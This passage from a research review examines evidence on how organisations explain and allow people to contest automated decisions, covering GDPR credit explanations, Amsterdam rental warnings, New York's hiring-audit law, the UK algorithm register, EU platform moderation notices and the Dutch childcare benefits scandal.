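The researchers could not say that any of the four explanations complied with the GDPR. The experts found them hard to follow, and several wanted plain text instead of or alongside charts. They also thought the SHAP charts and the counterfactuals didn't give customers an adequate way to check whether a refusal was lawful and fair. Two interviewees argued strongly for adding a justification. But some commented that explanations aren't meant to establish lawfulness, and that a lawyer cares mainly about an efficient procedure, whether or not anyone understands the rules.

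One expert liked the counterfactuals because a customer could use them to check that the bank had entered her data correctly, which is what Ruth needs to do. But the researchers printed the customer's data beside all three individual explanations, so this check may depend on the printed data rather than on the counterfactuals.

Each expert saw one customer whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had classed wrongly. Their answers for the two customers hardly differed. This makes sense for disclosure, because a bank doesn't know which refusals are mistakes when it writes the letters.

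The researchers analysed the answers using grounded theory, a method that builds themes from what people say instead of starting with a prepared list. Two of them, one with a legal perspective and the other with a technical one, separately labelled the answers sentence by sentence, then grouped the labels and agreed on the main themes. The researchers acknowledge that they asked some leading questions and recruited through their own professional network, mostly reaching academics.

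The role assigned to the experts may also have affected their answers. In the questionnaire, they saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customers over the explanations. In the interviews, where they could also give their personal opinions, some did, and one saw "conflicts in many dimensions".

### A warning letter to people who rent out their homes

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read an invented letter in which their own city said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental, gave them a first warning, and mentioned a possible fine of up to €21,750. They could object by phone within six weeks. The researchers modelled the case on a system that Amsterdam had designed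 to rank reports from neighbours and rental platforms but had not put into use.

The participants then read an information sheet about the system. It included a feature attribution, which gave +3.87 for "street code" and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. All 21 first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they couldn't learn this from the numbers. One objected that the probability "could be based on a thousand things" and asked what they had done wrong.

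Even a perfectly faithful attribution could not have answered that. In Amsterdam's design, the model only helps decide which reports deserve attention, and a supervisor then investigates whether the rental is illegal. An explanation of the model would therefore leave out the reason for a warning, which should be what the supervisor found, such as an advertisement for the flat on dates when the owner had no permit.

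People also wanted different things depending on their situation. Those who had broken the rules would accept a warning backed by evidence, and those with a licence could show it. Someone who had never rented out the flat would have the harder task of proving that they hadn't. Some participants began to question the algorithm itself, but only in that last situation.

The researchers recruited 21 people, seven each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Those with little knowledge were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they didn't know how they would use the information. People with more knowledge wanted to ask about the data, especially privacy and bias. Only those with experience of AI fairness expected to use details of the model and its development, and just two of the 21 worked on AI from a fairness perspective.

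Participants generally wanted a human reviewer, who they thought could handle unclear cases and, unlike a computer, change the result. Many also wanted help from an independent person with legal and technical knowledge. They thought a challenge to the system itself would be more feasible if several people brought it jointly. They agreed that correcting the computer's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

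The lead researcher labelled the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. Colleagues coded part of the material and reviewed the groups. Yurrita and colleagues published the codebook, so others can trace each finding to the quotations behind it. But all the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so even those who knew little about AI were probably better prepared for official letters than many people who receive them.

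### Regulation experts and French welfare

In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts from European universities and public institutions, some of whom had helped draft the EU's AI Act or its earlier ethics guidelines. In online sessions of about 90 minutes, the experts sorted 40 cards naming ways to explain or challenge a system, commented on a map of the research literature, and discussed a model that France's family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The experts advised both the agency and an invented claimant whom the model had flagged.

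The experts used "explanation" in two senses, which Schmude and colleagues call descriptive and normative. A descriptive explanation covers how the system works. A normative one covers the reasons and rules behind the system's decisions and its use, and is close to justification. The experts often treated explanation as a precondition for contestation, and one said that "contesting presupposes understanding". But a lawyer in *The explanation dialogues* thought that customers could contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation. That seems right for a simple factual error like the one in Ruth's file.

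Understanding a decision may also not be enough. One expert thought the flagged claimant "doesn't stand a chance", because the model's indicators were biased against people like her and she could hardly change them. An accurate explanation of her score might only confirm that the agency had followed its own rules. Several experts therefore thought individual challenges would be ineffective until someone dealt with the underlying policy. They saw more promise in collective action, such as class actions or campaigns against a pattern of decisions.

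When advising the agency, the experts worried about volume, and one predicted that an agency that explained its decisions properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". In the Dublin experiment on court rulings, however, explanations made people less inclined to appeal. Neither is good evidence about a welfare office, because the experts were guessing and the participants in the experiment had not lost anything themselves.

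The researchers looked for themes across the transcripts and compared how people sorted the cards. Experts often put explanation methods in a single group but spread ways of contesting decisions across several, such as appeals, audits and court action. Many knew the legal routes well but knew little about the out-of-court ones. The researchers withheld the experts' occupations to protect their anonymity, so readers can't tell whether lawyers answered differently from computer scientists.

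### Proposals from researchers and designers

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* is a proposal and reports no new interviews. Under this proposal, whether a disclosure is meaningful depends on its audience. For example, Murray-Rust and colleagues say a freedom of information request may baffle one citizen but be useful to an organised group. They also imagine a benefits system that tells an applicant which facts led to a refusal and reassesses her case if she replies that one is wrong. Evidence that people want such things comes from other work they cite, such as Finnish workshops in which residents asked for human review and choices about consent.

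Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, also make proposals, but base them on their experience of describing systems at the UK's welfare department, the BBC and the National Health Service. They used the descriptions in discussions with the public but report the responses elsewhere, so this paper is evidence of how hard it is to write a good description rather than of what readers need.

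The welfare department and the BBC chose which of their systems the researchers could describe. The researchers had hoped for major systems, but most were small and still in development. Bates and colleagues recommend that organisations involve outsiders in deciding what to disclose, and that descriptions include a system's social effects and any remaining uncertainties. They also cite UK surveys in which people regularly say they want to know who has access to their data and where it is stored, information that neither SHAP charts nor counterfactuals provide.

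### Where the groups agree and differ

Lawyers, designers and affected people broadly agree that an explanation should address the person's own situation in plain language and help them do something about it. Many also like the idea of a short explanation with more detail for those who want it.

Views differ more on what people should be told about the model. One lawyer in *The explanation dialogues* wanted to know how the model worked regardless of the decision's outcome, and several experts favoured combining general information with an explanation of the individual case. Most of the people who rented out their homes wanted the evidence against them first, and many had no use for technical details. Murray-Rust and colleagues also want organisations to explain why they commissioned a system and how they use it. Organisations could send the technical material to the advisers and campaigners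 who can use it.

The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted the city to take responsibility for catching its own mistakes, whereas designers often want citizens to help shape systems. One interviewee said employees should contest the AI's output before sending a letter. Another said the city should answer to the citizen even if a contractor had built the system. The regulation experts were more concerned with how legislators, agencies and developers would divide the work, and one thought citizens also had a duty not to use appeals merely to cause delay. A city can involve residents in designing a system, but it would still owe each of them a correct decision.

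Everyone who discussed appeals saw some role for people, but they had different people in mind. The regulation experts mentioned mediators and ombudspersons as well as courts. The affected people wanted a reviewer who would listen to them, and many wanted someone independent on their side. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, considered people who already help applicants for public services. Karusala and colleagues suggest that a system could ask applicants whether they want it to connect them with a helper, instead of just printing contact details.

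The 2023 lending experiment by Yurrita, Draws and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight improved fairness ratings. The wish for a human reviewer is compatible with this finding, because a reviewer who hears the applicant's side is very different from an overseer she never meets.

### Requests that could become rules

Several of these requests could become rules about process.

| Request | Possible rule | What an inspector could miss |
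|---|---|---|
| The concrete reason for a warning | The letter lists each alleged fact, its date and source, and the law it breaches | Whether the facts are true |
| A human reviewer | The letter names someone who did not make the decision and can overturn it | Whether the reviewer listens |
| Independent help | The organisation offers to put the person in touch with an outside adviser | Whether the adviser is any good |
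| A conversation before a warning | Records show that staff contacted the person at least two weeks earlier | Whether staff considered the reply |
| Compensation for mistakes | The organisation pays a fixed sum when it withdraws a mistaken warning | Mistakes that nobody discovers |

The rule on compensation could discourage organisations from admitting mistakes, so someone independent would have to decide which warnings were wrong. Requests for empathy, or for detail suited to each reader, are harder to turn into rules. An inspector could confirm that a letter has a short version and a long one, but not that either suits the reader.

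### Small samples and imagined decisions

Interviews are better at finding needs than at showing how common they are. If one person in ten has a particular need, a random sample of 21 people would include no one with that need about 11% of the time, and a sample of nine about 39% of the time. None of the actual samples was random, so the real risk could be higher. The verdict on LORE comes from only four experts, and a fifth could have changed it.

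The cases were also hypothetical. The French welfare system is real, but the loan applicant, the flagged claimant and the warning letters were invented. Someone facing a fine of €21,750 might care more about a free lawyer, or about getting the matter over with, than someone paid €25 to discuss it for an hour.

What people ask for also depends on what they think might have gone wrong. If an interviewer asked Ruth what she wanted from her bank, she might say a clear reason and a phone number. She would have little cause to ask for her recorded card balance unless she suspected it was wrong.

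The interviews may also have created some needs. Some participants raised concerns about the holiday-rental system only after reading the information sheet, which changed what they wanted to contest. A few told Yurrita and colleagues that they would not have looked at the sheet if the interview hadn't required it.

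## Observation of notices and disclosures in use

Researchers can give people an information sheet to read in an interview, but in ordinary life people have to find a disclosure themselves, and the organisation may never have published one. Auditors and researchers have collected notices, register entries and statements of reasons as the public would encounter them. They can then judge whether an organisation made a disclosure, whether it met the written standard, and whether anyone could have used it to challenge a decision. The evidence is strongest on whether disclosures exist and weakest on whether they help people challenge decisions.

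### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated tools on job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. In autumn 2023, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

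The other employers may still have complied with the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets this test, so two companies could use identical software and only one would have to post an audit. An employer with no audit online may also have no such tool, or may have put the audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation has complied. When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

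Some employers probably hid bad results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had shown large differences between groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 86% of the audits, they couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, even though the law requires it, and in 62% they couldn't find which jobs the tool was for. Some audits used invented applicants, and at least one gave them random scores.

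The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, although New York's law sets no minimum. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of the audits they reviewed. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios and the second sample was larger and later.

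Missing data make the ratios unreliable. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such gaps could move a group's selection rate:

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\leq\;\text{selection rate}\;\leq\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Here $n$ is the number of known applicants from the group, $s$ is the number of those selected, and $x$ is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all 50 applicants of unknown group were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. On the extreme assumption that they were all rejected, 70% of the published ratios for which the researchers could do the calculation might be below 0.8. If the applicants of unknown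 group resembled the known ones, the share would be 28%.

An audit can also pool several jobs or employers. Suppose a company's tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse work, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office work. In each job, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1 because the tool selects 90 of 200 people in each group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's official example appears to recommend this kind of pooling.

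DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

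This makes the number of complaints a poor guide to how well the law works. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's commissioner told the city council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and had no expertise in AI. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has a new commissioner and more staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

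Even a complete audit would show a rejected applicant only how groups fared, not her own score or whether the software had misread her CV. Wright and colleagues found that none of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and that only three notices listed the types of data the tool used. The law creates no appeal against a rejection, so it produces no figures on appeals or reversals.

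Claimants can get more evidence by suing. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) sorts 39 employment cases by the claimants' access to evidence and by outcome. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had full access in its case against iTutorGroup, whose software rejected older applicants, and won a $365,000 settlement. An applicant who accused Sirius XM's screening software of race discrimination had no access, and the case was unresolved. This comparison is weak evidence that access decides cases, because a federal agency has far more power and money than one applicant. A New York audit would not have exposed iTutorGroup's rule, since the audits cover race and sex but not age.

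### The UK's register of public-sector algorithms

A public register saves people from searching through company websites. The UK government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory across central government in 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. Only about six came from the voluntary years, which is good evidence that making the register compulsory helped. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 records by spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives an undated count of 136, from 73 public bodies.

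It is harder to say what share of the government's tools this covers. Departments met a target to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every tool they had identified by that March as within the rules. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* overstates the result by calling it "a full picture" of how central government services use algorithms, because the target left out the public bodies attached to departments, and departments drew up the list of tools themselves. The list also goes out of date quickly. In *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister told Parliament that departments were deploying a growing number of AI tools.

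New York City has a similar problem with the tools its agencies use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare their tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but agencies could be using more tools, reporting them more honestly, or both.

Researchers can get a better denominator by starting from organisations they know the rules cover. RIMPA's *Automated Decision-Making and FOI* (2026) describes how Australia's information regulator did this by checking the websites of 23 agencies that legislation authorises to automate decisions. Even then, an agency with nothing about automated decisions on its website might have the legal power to automate them but not use it.

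A promise to publish information can also delay its disclosure. Someone asked the UK's welfare department for a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the register. According to a decision notice from the Information Commissioner's Office, the department replied in February 2025 that it had the list but was withholding it because it intended to publish the information later.

Complete records may still contain little information. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) compares the two most developed European standards for registers. The Dutch standard requires an organisation to state whether a system learns from data, but has no further headings for how the system works. The other, from a network of European cities, is voluntary. It requires a description of the training data but does not prescribe the wording.

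For someone with a grievance, the main weakness of a register is that it describes tools rather than individual decisions. A benefits claimant could learn that a department uses a fraud model and perhaps how to appeal, but not whether the model flagged her. The British template includes a question about routes of appeal but none about how many people used them or won. Officials also considered including mechanisms for appealing against algorithm-assisted decisions but thought this inappropriate while the standard was a pilot, according to the Open Government Partnership, which reviews governments' promises on transparency. The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it evaluated the records' effect on public understanding and trust. However, a claimant could trust the department more after reading a record and still be unable to dispute its decision.

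### Why platforms remove content

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. Platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these statements, which the eight largest social media platforms submitted between March and October 2024.

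Every platform filled in the required fields, so the disclosures passed the simplest formal test. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of the optional fields. Platforms must give the type of violation, but they can choose a vague category for content outside the "scope of platform service". They chose this category for an average of 41% of statements, only slightly less than the 43% in an earlier period.

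Some entries were impossible or implausible. On 10 May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements in which it claimed to have acted on content before anyone had posted it, though these made up about 0.1% of its statements that day. X reported making 99% of its decisions manually and without delay, although it mostly acted on synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard for people to spot at scale.

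A specific entry can be very useful to outsiders. In September 2024, LinkedIn labelled a large batch of removed comments as harmful to civic debate or elections. Researchers could then see that LinkedIn had removed the comments about 45 days after people posted them. The researchers couldn't explain most other surges in removals because the labels were too general.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) read a much smaller sample more closely, taking one statement from each of 25 platforms. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked the grades.

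| What a reader might ask | Answered in full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decided? | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| What is the restriction, and where and for how long does it apply? | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| What facts did the platform rely on? | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Could someone work through the decision again? | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| How can the user challenge it? | 0 | 0 | 25 |

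In 18 of the statements, or 24 on a stricter reading, the platform did not explain in the free text why the item broke the rule. One platform gave a good explanation, stating that it removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions it didn't use. The developer could check that claim and either fix the extension or object. Another platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

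A required field can produce a false entry. *Automated Transparency* (2024) lists the date of the content among the database's mandatory fields. In one statement in Brandes's sample, the platform admitted that the people who made the decision hadn't known this date, and that it had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the form.

The law requires platforms to tell users how to seek redress, but the public database has no field for these instructions, so users may have received instructions that researchers cannot see. Platforms publish total numbers of complaints and reversed decisions separately, in their transparency reports. These totals show how often appeals succeed, but researchers can't match them to individual statements to find out whether clearer reasons led to better appeals.

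Outsiders also rely on the platforms' own accounts. Brandes altered an invented record to hide a dissenting vote, and the altered version still passed all four of the study's automatic checks. A reader could have discovered the change only by comparing the record with a log someone else kept. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which one respondent described co-workers changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

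### What happens when people ask

Researchers can request information themselves instead of relying on what organisations choose to publish. Before the GDPR, Clive Norris and colleagues sent 184 requests for personal data to organisations such as banks, shops and public authorities in ten European countries. In 43% of cases, they received neither their data nor a legitimate reason for refusal. In 71%, the organisation ignored their question about automated decisions or didn't answer it as the law required. Jef Ausloos and Pierre Dewitte contacted about sixty online services in 2017 and also found that most handled requests badly, often because staff did not know what the law required.

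Jacob Dexe and colleagues tested the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a study published in 2020, customers asked seven insurers, which together held 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market, how they set premiums. At least three of the replies probably came too late to comply with the GDPR. Asked the same question, some insurers listed factors, while others described their logic or gave examples. A 2022 study extended the method to 26 insurers in five countries. It again found gaps in the replies and suggested that differences between translations of the GDPR might explain some of them.

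These studies are better evidence of ordinary practice than court cases are, because the researchers chose whom to ask. But an insurer may believe that the right doesn't cover its pricing, so a reply with little detail isn't always a breach. The customers were asking about a price, not disputing a refusal, so the studies can't show whether a reply would have helped someone overturn a refusal. The studies also predate the CJEU's 2025 ruling that explanations must let people understand and challenge a decision. SCHUFA's 2023 letters gave more detail than a list of factors, but recipients still had to sue for the weights.

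A new study could recruit people who had just been refused credit, help half of them request their data and an explanation, and follow everyone for a year. It would count the errors found, the complaints made and the decisions reversed in each group.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits case shows what can happen when an authority tells people too little for years. Between the mid-2000s and 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit, so a parent who had received €10,000 could owe all of it because of a missing €100.

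From 2013, a learning model scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of its features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff saw the score without the reasons for it, so they couldn't have explained it to a parent. The model was only part of the problem, because a separate anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the payments of parents who used them.

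Parents received letters stopping their benefit, asking for more proof or demanding repayment. The National Ombudsman investigated one group of 232 families in 2017 and found that the authority had stopped their payments without proper grounds and left them waiting far too long for answers to their objections. Parents often couldn't find out which document was missing. They didn't know their risk scores, or whether they were on an internal list of suspected fraudsters. When some finally obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages.

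Several disclosures might have helped, each with a different part of the problem:

| Disclosure | What it could have exposed | What would still have been in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A letter naming the missing document or unpaid sum | A factual mistake, or a huge demand over a small debt | Courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 |
| The parent's complete file | What evidence the authority held and why it had suspected her | She would have needed to ask, and probably to find a lawyer |
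| A register entry for the model | That a computer helped choose whom to investigate | Officials could have described it without mentioning nationality |
| The model's features, with selection rates by nationality | Discrimination in choosing cases | It would not have revealed the repayment rule |
| Yearly figures on repayments and successful objections | That the same thing was happening to thousands of families | Somebody with power would have had to act on them |

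The specific letter would probably have exposed mistakes soonest, because every affected parent would have received it and many could have checked it against their own bank statements. It didn't need to explain the model, since parents would have learned from an explanation of the risk score why officials had looked at them, but not why they owed €10,000. No parent could have detected the discrimination from her own letter. Detecting it would have required figures on the model's selections or an inspector with access to the model.

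Disclosure alone might not have ended the injustice quickly. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. The public did not learn of the memo until 2020. But the Ombudsman also called for compensation in a public report in August 2017, and the country's highest administrative court still upheld the all-or-nothing rule for another two years.
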